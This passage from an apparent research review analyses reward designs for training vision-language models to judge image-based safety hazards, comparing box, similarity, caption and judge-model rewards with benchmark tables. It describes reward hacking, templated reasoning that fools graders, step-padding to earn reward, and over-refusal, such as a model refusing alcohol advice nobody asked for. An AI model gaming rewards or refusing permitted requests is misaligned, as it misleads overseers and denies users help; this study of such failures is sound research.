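| Flags the scene, wrong principle, rough boxes (IoUs sum to 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1.35 |

Training would reinforce the rollout in which the model tells the robot to go ahead, and discourage one in which it correctly warns the user. The first kind of rollout is probably rare, because a model that boxes the raw chicken as a hazard will usually call the scene unsafe. Counting the boxes toward the reward only when the verdict is right would remove the problem.

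The model has to write the boxes in a set layout, but Lu and colleagues don't reward the layout separately. If the program can't find a valid box in the text, the IoU is 0, so the box reward already enforces the layout. This avoids rewarding the model for well-formed boxes in the wrong place. However, a well-placed box with a missing bracket gets no more reward than a useless one, which is another reason to teach the layout by fine-tuning first.

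They also decided not to reward the description of each object's state, since there are many correct ways to word it. For the microwave, though, the hazard depends on the state. The reward for the intermediate steps doesn't distinguish "metal" from "ceramic", so the model has to learn that distinction from the terms that score its conclusion.

### What the box rewards changed

Lu and colleagues retrained the 4B model without some or all of the box rewards and tested every version on the same 512 unsafe and 272 safe scenes as before. People had checked these scenes, and none of them appear in the training data. The table gives percentages, except for the two IoU columns:

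| Model | Unsafe scenes flagged | Hazard explained correctly | Safe scenes flagged | Target IoU | Hazard IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.67 | 33.14 | 29.31 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| No box rewards | 90.98 | 50.98 | 42.35 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| No reward for the target box | 90.00 | 56.27 | 37.03 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| No reward for the hazard box | 85.49 | 50.20 | 22.43 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| HomeGuard-4B, all rewards | 90.00 | 63.72 | 21.96 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

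The box rewards made no real difference to how many dangerous scenes the model caught, but they roughly halved the false alarms, from about 115 of the 272 safe images to about 60. Training without them raised the share of unsafe scenes flagged by 24 points and the share of safe scenes flagged by 13 points, so the model partly learned to flag more scenes overall. The mix of scenes in HomeSafe encourages this, because a model that calls every scene unsafe gets the verdict right 64% of the time.

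The explanations also improved. Among the unsafe scenes the model flagged, it gave the right reason 56% of the time without box rewards and 71% with them.

The reward for the target box seems to account for most of the drop in false alarms, since removing only that reward raised them to 37.03%. Removing only the reward for the hazard box hardly affected false alarms, but the model caught fewer hazards and explained fewer of them correctly. A plausible explanation is that boxing the bowl makes the model describe the bowl in the image, so it is less likely to give general warnings about microwaves.

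The hazard box is harder to interpret because it partly repeats the verdict. Gemini's instructions required it to leave the list of surrounding hazards empty when it planned a safe scene, so a model that draws a hazard box has more or less labeled the scene unsafe. The target box doesn't reveal the verdict, since safe and unsafe scenes both have one, so its effect on false alarms is better evidence that grounding improves decisions.

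Unexpectedly, the version with no box rewards located surrounding hazards better (0.41) than the version rewarded only for the target box (0.26). Rewarding the target box may make the model worse at locating surrounding hazards, or results may vary a lot between training runs. Lu and colleagues report no spread across repeated runs, so the 4.5-point drop in hazards caught is less certain than the 20-point gap in false alarms.

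Prompting the untrained model for the four steps reduced false alarms from 29.31% to 23.53%, almost as low as the fully trained model's rate, but the model still caught only 70.07% of the hazards. Training with boxes raised that figure to 90% and kept false alarms low. Giving the untrained model the correct boxes raised the share of hazards it caught from 66.67% to 84.71%, which suggests that information about the hazard's location helps a lot. Some of that gain may come from the leak just described, because a hazard box in the prompt reveals that a hazard is present.

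Results on other benchmarks are positive but less striking. On SafeAgentBench, which uses images from a household simulator, the 4B model flagged 71.08% of unsafe scenes, up from 63.67% for its untrained version, and 20.58% of safe ones, down from 36.46%. On MSSBench it flagged 64.47% of unsafe scenes, up from 51.31%, while false alarms fell only from 23.68% to 21.05%. These gains make it unlikely that HomeGuard relies mainly on traces of editing, but they come from the whole training process, not just the boxes.

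The boxes also help the robot. When Lu and colleagues passed HomeGuard's warnings and hazard areas to a planning model, the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 29.54% to 45.65%. In one case, the planner used the box around a laptop to move the laptop out of the way before pouring a drink.

### Matching a crop to words

HomeGuard needs a reference box for every object that matters. Xu and colleagues avoid that cost in Fine-Grained RLAIF by checking whether the region that the model zooms in on resembles the annotated hazard terms. CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors so that a program can compare them, supplies the similarity score:

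$$S = \max_{h}\ \text{sim}(\text{crop}, h), \qquad E = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S > 0.4 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ ranges over the hazard terms, and $E$ is the evidence reward. For the term "smudged HNO3 label", a close crop of the bottle should pass, and a crop of an empty wall should fail.

The check is looser than IoU. The formula doesn't penalise large crops, so a region covering half the laboratory could pass if it looked enough like a scene with a chemical label in it. A crop of the wrong bottle might pass for the same reason.

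Xu and colleagues tried several thresholds:

| Threshold | Zooms per response | Variance of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.90 | 0.115 | 87.2% |
| 0.35 | 2.25 | 0.088 | 89.1% |
| 0.40 | 1.75 | 0.070 | 90.0% |
| 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.102 | 88.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.158 | 85.6% |

A lenient threshold rewards zooming more often, so the model zooms more, and a strict one discourages it. Accuracy varies by only 4.4 points across the range of thresholds, or about ten of the 240 test images. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of stability. It may equally mean that the evidence reward has little influence on a test that mainly checks whether the reply names and explains the hazard.

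Removing the reward lowered accuracy, particularly on subtle hazards. Giving the untrained model the zoom tool raised its scores by only 3 to 15 points, depending on the domain. Replacing CLIP with three similar encoders also gave good results, but all four encoders learned to match images with text, so they could miss the same things.

### A safety score that followed its captions

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, found such a blind spot in a related use of CLIP. Some researchers train simulated vehicles with a safety score that compares each video frame with a list of captions. Tetteh and Fleming studied one for a racing simulator, with four safe captions (such as "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely") and four dangerous ones (such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier"). The score is the frame's average similarity to the safe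 captions minus its average similarity to the dangerous ones.

They applied the score to recordings of cars whose training had never involved it, so the cars could not have learned to influence it. Over 130 collisions, the score dropped about twenty steps before contact. It looked as if CLIP could see the crash coming, but several checks pointed to another explanation:

- The drop was large when the nearest hazard was far away (1.37 standard deviations) and small when it was close (0.34, not clearly different from zero). A hazard detector should show the opposite pattern.
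- Similarity to the average of all eight captions, with no distinction between safe and dangerous, reproduced 73% of the drop.
- Negating the safe captions hardly mattered. Similarity to them fell by 0.53 standard deviations in the original wording and by 0.51 after the rewrite ("the racecar is not centered on the track and is not driving safely").
- Captions about unrelated things, such as a bowl of fruit, reversed the effect.

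Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mostly measures how much a frame looks like a racecar on a track. That resemblance weakens when the car veers off, often before any obstacle comes into view.

In a separate driving simulator, the score scaled a bonus during training. The rate of catastrophic failures was 28.1% without the score, 19.2% with it, and 17.6% when a constant replaced it. A constant contains no information about hazards, so the improvement didn't depend on seeing them. The gap between the constant and no score was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, so its size is uncertain.

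Fine-Grained RLAIF differs from this setup in ways that should help it. It scores a small region instead of a whole frame, uses terms specific to each picture, and adapts its CLIP encoder to the domain. Tetteh and Fleming also found that a larger version of CLIP separated safe from dangerous captions better, and they don't claim that all such scores are useless. However, the evidence reward has no safe captions to compare against. It measures only resemblance, which is the part of the racing score that turned out to follow the scene. A clean bottle of water on the same bench might score nearly as high for "smudged HNO3 label" as the acid does.

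### When a noisy score is good enough

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity score is noisy for small or hidden hazards, but they argue that it only has to give better crops higher rewards on average, because GRPO uses only the differences between rollouts. All the crops in a group come from the same picture and are scored against the same hazard terms, so any similarity to those terms that the crops have in common cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean.

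The threshold weakens this reply. Suppose four crops have similarities of 0.47, 0.44, 0.43 and 0.42, and only the first shows the label. The raw scores rank it highest, but all four pass the threshold of 0.4 and earn the same reward.

How much noise is tolerable has a fairly precise answer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a grader that makes mistakes. Their key quantity is

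$$J = \Pr(\text{reward} \mid \text{good output}) - \Pr(\text{reward} \mid \text{bad output}).$$

If $J$ is positive, training still moves the model towards good outputs, and noise mainly slows it down. If $J$ is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. Experiments on Python programming with artificial noise matched these predictions. An encoder that accepts 80% of the crops showing the hazard and 30% of the crops missing it has $J = 0.5$, which is good enough to learn from. An encoder that accepts 60% of both has $J = 0$, so the model can't learn from it.

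$J$ is very likely positive for obvious hazards. It is less certain to be positive for a faint, partly hidden label, because a sharp picture of a harmless bottle could match the words better than a blurry picture of the dangerous one. Fine-Grained RLAIF targets these hard cases. The average can also hide a consistent mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives. If crops of one kind of harmless bottle always pass, the model can learn to zoom in on those bottles.

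Xu and colleagues could measure $J$ directly by having people mark which crops show the hazard, then checking how often the encoder accepts crops with and without it. They could also borrow the negated-caption test and see whether "clearly labelled water" earns the reward about as often as "smudged HNO3 label".

### Rewarding a caption that a blind model can use

SafeCap does without both boxes and image similarity, since it rewards a caption only when a text-only model, working from that caption alone, reaches the same safety status as the trained model. Ma and colleagues define the two main rewards as

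$$R_{\text{answer}} = u(a)\,\gamma^{h(a)}, \qquad R_{\text{caption}} = g \cdot u(c).$$

A judge model rates the answer's helpfulness $u(a)$ and its risk $h(a)$ from 0 to 5. Because $\gamma$ is 0.35, each extra point of risk cuts the reward by about two thirds. The caption's rating $u(c)$, also from 0 to 5, measures how much concrete detail it gives. The factor $g$ is 1 if the two models agree on safety and 0 otherwise. A malformed output gets neither reward.

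Ma and colleagues normalise each reward within the group before adding them, weighting the answer at 1 and the caption and layout at 0.5 each. This stops a tied group from inflating a small bonus, so the caption's influence stays at half of the answer's. Removing this step lowered the safety score by 2.74 points for direct answers and 2.02 for answers given after a caption.

Small differences can still cause problems with separate normalisation. A flat refusal scores 0 because it has no helpfulness, while a harmful answer with the highest ratings for both helpfulness and risk scores $5 \times 0.35^5 \approx 0.026$. If seven rollouts refuse flatly and one gives the harmful answer, the harmful one gets +2.65 from the answer term. The caption term would subtract 1.32 if the text-only model refused, but the total would still be positive. A single helpful refusal in the group is enough to prevent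 this, because a refusal that engages with the request scores more than 0.026.

The results for four versions of Qwen3.5 are below, using the same safety and vision averages as the comparison with SafeGRPO. "Base" again marks a model without instruction tuning.

| Model | Safety before, direct answer | Safety before, caption first | Safety after, caption first | Vision before, caption first | Vision after, caption first |
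|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 51.22 | 41.99 | 45.98 | 45.59 | 51.96 |
| 2B-Base | 35.04 | 41.72 | 45.40 | 38.98 | 46.12 |
| 4B | 57.00 | 50.43 | 57.06 | 51.98 | 56.49 |
| 4B-Base | 38.31 | 40.43 | 59.39 | 53.13 | 53.05 |

Training improved safety for every model that wrote a caption first. Before training, however, writing a caption made the two instruction-tuned models much less safe, and training mostly made up for that loss. The trained 4B model with a caption is as safe as the untrained 4B model without one, but the trained 2B model with a caption is still less safe than the untrained 2B model without one.

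The 4B-Base model gained 19 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised the score by less than 3 points, and so did direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Three repeat runs that stopped halfway through training all scored well above the starting point. In a sample of 100 responses, human reviewers agreed with the automatic judge every time. About half of the gain comes from FigStep, where the score rose from 35.80 to 84.00.

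The results on MSSBench, where a model that ignores the image gets about 50%, are less encouraging. After training, the four models scored between 49.29 and 52.04, and the 4B-Base model did slightly worse than before. If the caption reward had taught the models to notice what changes between two pictures, it should have shown on this benchmark.

Ma and colleagues also tested the captions directly by giving them to the text-only model and scoring its answers. For the 4B-Base model, the safety score of those answers fell from 42.80 to 39.62 over training, even though the model's own answers became much safer. A stronger text-only model scored 44.34 on the same captions, so the score also depends on the text-only model's ability. But the improvement in the 4B-Base model's own answers evidently didn't come from captions that gave a text-only model more information about the danger.

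The ablations support this, since the answer reward contributes over twice as much to safety as the caption reward. A published example also supports it. In the example, a user asks how to buy the object in one picture from the website in another. Before training, the model's caption already described a pistol and a marketplace for illicit goods, but its answer explained how to place the order. After training, the caption described much the same things, but the model refused.

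## Judge models that grade the whole rationale

Rewards for risk labels, cited rules and boxes each check one fact annotated in advance. In holistic grading, a judge model reads the whole rationale and scores several qualities together, usually coherence, use of evidence, grounding and awareness of the danger. In the microwave example, the judge can reward a rationale that notices the metal, explains the spark and suggests a ceramic bowl, even if nobody has annotated the bowl.

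Using a judge model to grade the whole rationale saves a lot of labelling, but the score is harder to interpret. A score of 8 means only that a particular judge, given a particular prompt, rated the text highly, perhaps for its evidence or its tidy structure.

Holistic scores also break ties between rollouts with the same verdict, since two scores from 1 to 10 will usually differ. GRPO then trains on these differences, which may come from the prose or from noise in the judge.

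*Genesis* (2026) applies this approach outside safety. It trains a model on visual reasoning with a judge that scores the steps for validity, completeness and consistency, and gives top priority to the correctness of the final answer.

### How SaFeR-VLM scores a rationale

In SaFeR-VLM, Yi and colleagues use a 7-billion-parameter judge, GRM-RL-7B, which receives the image, the request and the full output. It first checks for high-risk guidance given without specific precautions. If it finds any, it gives both the reasoning and the answer 1 out of 10 and stops grading. Heat and fire are on the list of high risks, and under the prompt's rules, phrases such as "be careful" don't count as precautions.

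An output that passes gets two scores from 1 to 10, each a weighted average:

- **Reasoning:** safety awareness (0.40), logical coherence (0.25), use of evidence and image grounding (0.25), and handling of uncertainty (0.10).
- **Answer:** correctness (0.30), usefulness (0.30), completeness (0.25), and safety and compliance (0.15).

The judge then subtracts 2 to 4 points from both scores if the grounding is missing or vague. An invented fact caps both scores at 4. A contradiction between the reasoning and the answer caps the reasoning score at 3 and the answer score at 4.

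Here is how three rationales for refusing to start the microwave might fare, with made-up sub-scores:

| Rationale | Coherence | Evidence | Safety awareness | Uncertainty | Weighted average | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bowl is metal, and metal can spark" (true) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8.7 | 9 |
| "Microwaves can cause fires" | 8 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6.55 | 3 to 5 |
| "The bowl is metal, and metal can spark" (the bowl is ceramic) | 9 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 6.95 | 4 at most |

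The weighted averages are only about two points apart, because grounding makes up a quarter of the score and a generic rationale can do well on everything else. Most of the gap between the final scores comes from the penalties, which apply only if the judge notices the problem. If it mistakes the ceramic bowl for metal, the false rationale gets a 9. The judge is no larger than the bigger of the two models it trains, so it could miss errors that they make.

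The judge also chooses the size of the grounding penalty, may adapt the default criteria, and calculates the weighted average in its own output. Yi and colleagues rescale the two scores to between 0 and 1, then add them to the small format term.

### Reflection on unsafe rollouts

When a rollout fails the safety check, the model receives a prompt to explain why its output was unsafe. It then writes a corrected output, using the original and the explanation as context. The judge scores the correction, and the training step uses both the explanation and the correction.

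The same happens to any rollout with a reasoning score of 3 or less. That includes every rollout the judge marks as contradictory and some safe ones with vague grounding.

The update leaves out the original unsafe output, so it doesn't directly make the model less likely to write that output again. The model learns to produce good corrections, and the benefit has to carry over to new requests, where there is no faulty draft to correct.

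Corrections are also compared with outputs that were safe from the start. Suppose that in a group of five, three rollouts are safe and score 7 for both reasoning and answer. The other two are unsafe, but their corrections score 9 for both. The corrections get an advantage of +1.22 and the safe rollouts get −0.82. Training then discourages the rollouts that needed no correction, although it should still help if the corrections are better replies.

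Reflection nevertheless gave a sizeable gain in the ablation.

### An ablation that averages two things

Yi and colleagues trained the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL with different parts of the method and averaged the results over six benchmarks:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.81 | 48.25 |
| Answer score only | 58.56 | 71.21 |
| Reasoning score only | 57.66 | 71.40 |
| Both scores | 63.83 | 75.16 |
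| Both scores and reflection | 70.15 | 78.97 |

The reasoning score and the answer score each give about the same gain on their own. Adding the reasoning score to the answer score raises safety by another 5.27 points and helpfulness by another 3.95.

The table doesn't show whether better reasoning made the replies safer. The test judge, GPT-4o-mini, grades the reasoning block and the answer block separately, and each number in the table is the average of the two grades. If the reasoning score had improved the rationales and left every reply unchanged, a rise of about 10.5 points in the reasoning block would have produced the same 5.27-point gain. The appendix to SaFeR-VLM includes the evaluation prompt but not the separate grades.

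The gain is also uneven: the reasoning score raised safety from 23.67 to 42.45 on MSSBench, but by only about 2.6 points on average across the other five benchmarks. In principle, MSSBench is the right place for a gain because its verdicts depend on the picture, but the safety score here doesn't measure the accuracy of those verdicts. A block counts as safe only if it earns the top mark, which the prompt describes as an ideal refusal that explains the risks and offers alternatives. The scale has no level for a plainly helpful reply to a harmless request, and half of MSSBench's original scenes are harmless. Some of the gain may therefore come from more elaborate warnings.

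A later test helps to separate the blocks. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-ToolKit*, retested SaFeR-VLM alongside their own method, with GPT-5-mini grading the answer and the reasoning separately. (The two papers share several authors, so this isn't a rival's test.) The table gives the share of outputs with the top mark for each quality, averaged over five benchmarks, and the average accuracy on five tests of general ability:

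| Model | Answer safety | Answer helpfulness | Reasoning rigour | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.39 | 45.04 | 4.98 | 58.67 |
| With SaFeR-VLM | 68.87 | 42.80 | 36.32 | 49.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.21 | 52.92 | 19.26 | 66.39 |
| With SaFeR-VLM | 76.55 | 47.11 | 46.66 | 61.05 |

SaFeR-VLM's safety gain remains in a retest that scores only the answer, so the method did more than make the reasoning look better. The helpfulness gain disappears, and general ability falls. The retest uses different benchmarks, cut-offs and a different judge, so the drop in helpfulness could partly reflect a stricter test. It covers only the complete method, so it doesn't show how much of the safety gain came from the reasoning score.

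### How much depends on the judge

The wording of the judge's prompt mattered more than either score. On BeaverTails-V, a set of safety-related questions about images, the 3B model scored 39.07 for safety and 25.85 for helpfulness after training with a simpler judge prompt, and 78.81 and 85.25 after training with the weighted criteria. The untrained model scored 58.39 for helpfulness, so training with the simpler prompt cut helpfulness by more than half.

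Specialised training also seems to matter more than size. On VLGuard, the model trained with the specialised 7B judge scored 82.03 for safety, compared with 76.70 when Qwen2.5-VL-72B was the judge. *SophiaVL-R1* (2025), which rewards the thinking process on general visual questions, also found that replacing its specially trained 3B judge with an untrained model of the same size gave the learner limited guidance.

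Vision is probably a judge's weak point, and *MJ1* (2026) found that judges become more accurate when they have to ground their judgement in the image, even without extra training. Yi and colleagues tell their judge to think step by step and note its deductions, but they don't ask it to describe the image before grading, which would be an easy step to add.

### SaFeR-ToolKit: reasoning as a list of named steps

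Xu, He and colleagues make the rationale easier to grade by having the model write it in a fixed form, as a series of virtual tool calls, each with a name and a short result. For the metal bowl, VISUAL-VERIFY might identify a metal bowl in a microwave, HARM-PREDICTOR might predict sparks, and BENIGN-PIVOT might return a ceramic bowl as an alternative.

A virtual tool such as VISUAL-VERIFY is a heading under which the model writes text, and calling it runs no program. The headings make it easy to see which checks are reported, but not whether the reports are true.

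The library has 60 tools: 12 for perception, 21 for reasoning and 27 for the decision. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training examples in two roles. As planner, it chose the tools, their order and a tone for the reply, and as responder it carried out the plan. The smaller model then trained in three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 examples taught it the format.
2. Direct preference optimisation on 18,654 pairs taught it to prefer good traces to damaged ones, for example traces with a missing check or invented content.
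3. GRPO on 6,000 prompts, with four rollouts each, rewarded its own traces and replies.

The GRPO reward is

$$R = 0.1\,F + 0.2\,D + 0.7\,S,$$

where $F$ is the format check, $D$ measures how many tools the model called and $S$ comes from a judge model, Qwen3-VL-32B. With $n$ calls, of which a share $\rho$ are repeats,

$$D = \min\left(1, \frac{\log(n+1)}{\log 7}\right)(1-\rho)$$

if $n$ is at least 3, and 0 otherwise. Three different calls earn 0.71 and six earn the full 1.

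The judge scores task success, safety, helpfulness and tool quality, which covers the choice of tools, factual accuracy and logical flow. $S$ combines these scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, in one of three ways:

| Case | $S$ |
|---|---|
| Safety below 0.6 | 0.2 × safety |
| Safety and task success both at least 0.6 | 0.40 × task + 0.20 × safety + 0.25 × helpfulness + 0.15 × tool quality |
| Safe, but task success below 0.6 | 0.50 × task + 0.20 × safety + 0.25 × helpfulness + 0.05 × tool quality, capped at 0.6 |

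The safety threshold works well. An output that fails it always gets less than 0.384 in total, however good its trace. An output that calls only two tools but scores 0.9 on everything gets 0.73.

The same output with six different calls would get 0.93, so the number of steps is worth up to 0.2. Tool quality is worth at most 0.105 (0.7 × 0.15). A model therefore has more to gain from adding steps than from improving the ones it has, even though "the bowl is metal, and metal sparks" may be all the reasoning a case needs. The number of tool calls rose significantly during the GRPO stage. Unlike Yi and colleagues, however, Xu, He and colleagues don't divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, so their method doesn't amplify small differences in tool quality.

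The results are much better than SaFeR-VLM's on the same tests. The 3B model scored 84.40 for answer safety, 71.13 for helpfulness and 78.87 for reasoning rigour, and the 7B model scored 86.34, 80.79 and 85.34. General ability rose by about half a point in both models.

One published example shows both the benefit and a weakness of training. A user shares a picture of someone drinking at the wheel and asks for the best ways to enjoy a hot drink. The untrained model notes in its rationale that this is unsafe, then gives six tips and a reminder about driving. The trained model identifies impaired driving as the problem, but its reply opens by refusing to give advice about alcohol, though the user never asked for any.

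### What grading the tools added

Xu, He and colleagues started from the 3B model after its second training stage and added parts of the GRPO reward:

| Reward | Answer safety | Answer helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 70.77 | 58.00 |
| Format, task, safety and helpfulness | 82.27 | 62.68 |
| The same, plus depth | 83.94 | 68.09 |
| The same, plus tool quality | 84.10 | 58.85 |
| All terms | 84.40 | 71.13 |

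Most of the safety gain came before the judge's tool-quality score was added to the reward. Without the depth term, adding that score raised safety by 1.83 points and lowered helpfulness by 3.83. With the depth term, it raised safety by 0.46 points and helpfulness by 3.04. Xu, He and colleagues suggest that grading tool quality alone makes the model stick to policy at the expense of exploratory replies, and that the depth term offsets this. That is possible, but without repeated runs, differences this small could also be due to chance.

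Reasoning rigour rose from 64.58 to 75.71 without a tool-quality score. The judge's prompt includes the rationale, which may have influenced all the scores, so the rise doesn't show that rewarding the answer was enough to improve the reasoning.

Another experiment removed groups of tools from the supervised examples. The 3B model scored 40.08 for safety with no tools and 65.91 with all three groups. It scored 64.70 with reasoning and decision tools but no perception tools, and 41.89 with perception tools alone. Perception tools, which are supposed to tie the decision to the picture, thus added very little by themselves.

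The comparison is rough because Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote new replies for the shortened traces, while the full set used Gemini's. Some of the 26-point gap between no tools and all tools may come from differences in reply quality.

### Training on the point where reasoning goes wrong

A single score for a whole rationale can't show which step caused a mistake. *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares alternative continuations from the same point. In its opening example, a picture shows a disinfectant and a toilet cleaner, and the user asks about using them. A model that calculates the quantities will help the user produce chlorine gas.

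Their method, Safety-aware Reasoning Path Optimization (SRPO), doesn't use reinforcement learning or a judge during training. For each step of a reasoning path, the model samples continuations until one reaches the reference answer and another doesn't. The loss for that step is

$$-k \log \sigma\big(\log p(\text{good}) - \log p(\text{bad})\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each continuation, $\sigma$ is the function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $k$ sets the strength. If the two continuations are equally likely, the loss is $0.69k$. It falls to $0.13k$ if the good one has a log-probability 2 higher, and rises to $2.13k$ if the bad one does, so the correction is strongest where the model prefers the mistake.

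If a rationale starts with "the bowl is metal", one continuation might add that metal can spark, while another might calculate the heating time. Both share the opening, so its probability cancels out and the training acts only on what follows. GRPO would instead lower the probability of the true observation along with the bad advice after it.

The definition of "good" is less precise. A continuation is good if it ends at the reference answer, even if the steps in between are wrong, so "All microwaves are dangerous, so don't start it" could count. Checking a free-form safety reply against a reference is also harder than checking a number, and the paper's formula requires only that the final step contain the reference answer.

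A second loss trains the model to imitate reference reasoning paths. These paths come from a new dataset of 4,779 image-request pairs, in which the image and the request are each harmless alone but unsafe together. Several AI agents wrote the requests and the reasoning, and people revised the results. Every pair is unsafe, so nothing in the training discourages over-refusal.

SRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MSSBench, where a model that refuses everything scores 50, from 55.36 to 73.89. On USBBench, needless refusals fell from 4.72% to 2.83%, and the success rate of attacks fell from 75.26% to 42.38%. LLaVA-NeXT, a model from a different family, improved similarly on MSSBench, from 56.35 to 71.20. These results are strong evidence that SRPO improved decisions as well as rationales.

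Cai and colleagues also compared SRPO with supervised fine-tuning and with two preference methods that compare whole rationales, direct preference optimisation and ORPO. SRPO did best on all six benchmarks, including their own RSBench, where GPT-4o judges the safety and usefulness of the reasoning. The preference methods' weaker results suggest that comparing continuations step by step helps. But those methods trained only on examples with both a correct and an incorrect path, and SRPO also learned from the reference paths.

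Cai and colleagues also varied the weight on the step-by-step comparison from 0.1 to 0.9. Very low and very high weights both did worse than 0.3. They did not test a weight of 0, which would have shown what the reference paths achieve alone. They chose 0.3 based on its results on RSBench, so their scores on that benchmark are probably a little too high.

### Does any of them isolate the rationale score?

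None of the three does so cleanly:

| Method | Most relevant comparison | What prevents a clean answer |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR-VLM | Answer score with and without the reasoning score | The results average the reasoning and the answer |
| SaFeR-ToolKit | GRPO reward with and without tool quality | The judge can see the rationale when it scores everything else |
| SRPO | Step-by-step comparison against whole-rationale methods | The training data differ, and no score grades the rationale |

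SaFeR-ToolKit comes closest to measuring how grading rationales affects decisions, because it reports answer safety separately. It attributes 0.5 to 1.8 points to the rationale score, compared with 11.5 to the basic reward. The rationale figure probably understates what grading rationales can do, because tool quality carried little weight and the basic reward may already have graded the reasoning indirectly. Still, none of these experiments shows that the rationale score alone has a large effect on decisions.

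A cleaner experiment would hide the rationale from the judge when it scores the reply, because a persuasive rationale may lead the judge to rate the same reply more highly. One model would train on that score alone, and another on that score plus a separate score for the rationale. Both would then be evaluated on tests that grade only the reply and include harmless requests.

Outside safety, *SAIL-RL* (2025) made a similar comparison by training an 8B model once with an answer reward alone and once with an added reward for the thinking. The added reward gave consistently better results on science and mathematics benchmarks. With the answer reward alone, the reasoning and the final answer became less consistent with each other late in training. These results are encouraging for safety training, where a rationale score can add more because a correct verdict is weaker evidence of sound reasoning.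 The score can also mislead more, because a judge can check a proof step by logic but has to look at the picture to know whether the bowl is metal.

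## Templated reasoning and how rewards produce it

A judge model that mistakes a ceramic bowl for a metal one will reward a rationale that makes the same mistake. It may also reward a generic rationale that would fit any kitchen, and a format check or keyword list is even more likely to do so. If generic rationales keep receiving full reward, training gives the vision-language model no incentive to write more specific ones.

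Templated reasoning produces rationales whose wording hardly changes with the input, so they carry little information about the case. An example is "The image shows a kitchen appliance. Appliances can be dangerous if used incorrectly, so caution is needed." A model could write this about the metal bowl, the ceramic bowl or a toaster, and follow it with any verdict.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, give a precise version of the idea. They study agents that learn planning, web navigation and similar tasks by reinforcement learning. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

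$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

$H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning $Z$ varies when the model answers the same input $X$ several times. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it. A model could write eight differently worded rationales for every picture while drawing on the same stock of phrases for all of them. $H(Z \mid X)$ would be high and $I(X;Z)$ close to zero, which Wang and colleagues call template collapse. Developers often monitor entropy during training, but it measures only the variety within one input, so it does not detect template collapse.

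By this formula, a model with one fixed text for harmful cases and another for harmless ones reveals at most one bit about the input, which is the verdict. Five fixed texts, enough to cover the label patterns in *HoliSafe*, reveal at most 2.3 bits.

### Outlines, short answers and standard refusals

Reasoning can follow a fixed outline without being templated. HomeGuard always works through the same four steps, but this is harmless if the objects, bounding boxes and states it fills in change with the image, as they should.

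Reasoning is not templated just because it is short. "Metal sparks, so use a ceramic bowl" has seven words, but it would be wrong for almost any other picture. Wang and colleagues distinguish templated reasoning from compressed reasoning, which varies little between samples but depends strongly on the input.

Standard refusals are harder to classify. If someone asks how to poison a neighbour, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is correct, and no accompanying picture could improve the decision. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten VLMs on directly harmful requests. Five refused more than 90% of the time whatever the image, including a blank image and none at all, which is how a model should respond to such requests. The same stock sentence is a problem when the danger depends on the picture, because the user learns nothing about the bowl and an operator can't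 tell whether the model noticed it.

### Signs that a developer can check

The simplest test for templated reasoning is to change the image and keep the request the same. If a metal bowl becomes ceramic and the rationale stays the same, the rationale didn't depend on the bowl. *SafetyPairs* (2025) provides over 1,500 pairs of images that differ only in the feature that matters for safety, which can be used for this test. The requests have to be harmless on their own, because a harmful request can correctly get the same standard refusal for both images, and that would look like a template.

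*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a stricter test, which edits out of the image a visual feature that the model's explanation cites and checks whether the new explanation stops citing it.

Another sign of templated reasoning is a list of objects that play no part in the argument. In "The image contains a microwave, a bowl and a window. I cannot assist with this request," the first sentence gives no reason for the refusal. A check for invented details would miss this if the objects are all in the picture.

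Wang and colleagues also offer an automated test that can run during training. For a batch of $P$ prompts, it computes the probability the model assigns to each prompt's reasoning under every prompt in the batch. The score is the share of cases in which the reasoning is most probable under its own prompt. With 64 prompts, fully templated reasoning scores about 1.56%, which is chance. Across their experiments, a related measure of input dependence had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

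For safety training, this test would need a batch of more similar prompts. A rationale that only mentions a microwave is easy to match to its prompt among 64 unrelated ones. A batch that contains both the metal bowl and the ceramic bowl would show whether the rationale identifies the bowl's material, which determines whether microwaving it is safe.

### The safety experiments of Yao and colleagues

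Yao and colleagues ran the most direct study of how safety rewards lead VLMs to produce templated reasoning. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task the reward is supposed to measure. They trained Qwen3-VL-Instruct at four sizes (2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters), first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO, using groups of eight rollouts.

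The data came from nine safety benchmarks. A large model, Qwen3.5-397B, rated the risk of every item. Items with no risk became harmless, items with high risk became harmful, and anything in between became ambiguous. After filtering, four benchmarks supplied the items:

| Set | Harmless | Harmful | Ambiguous |
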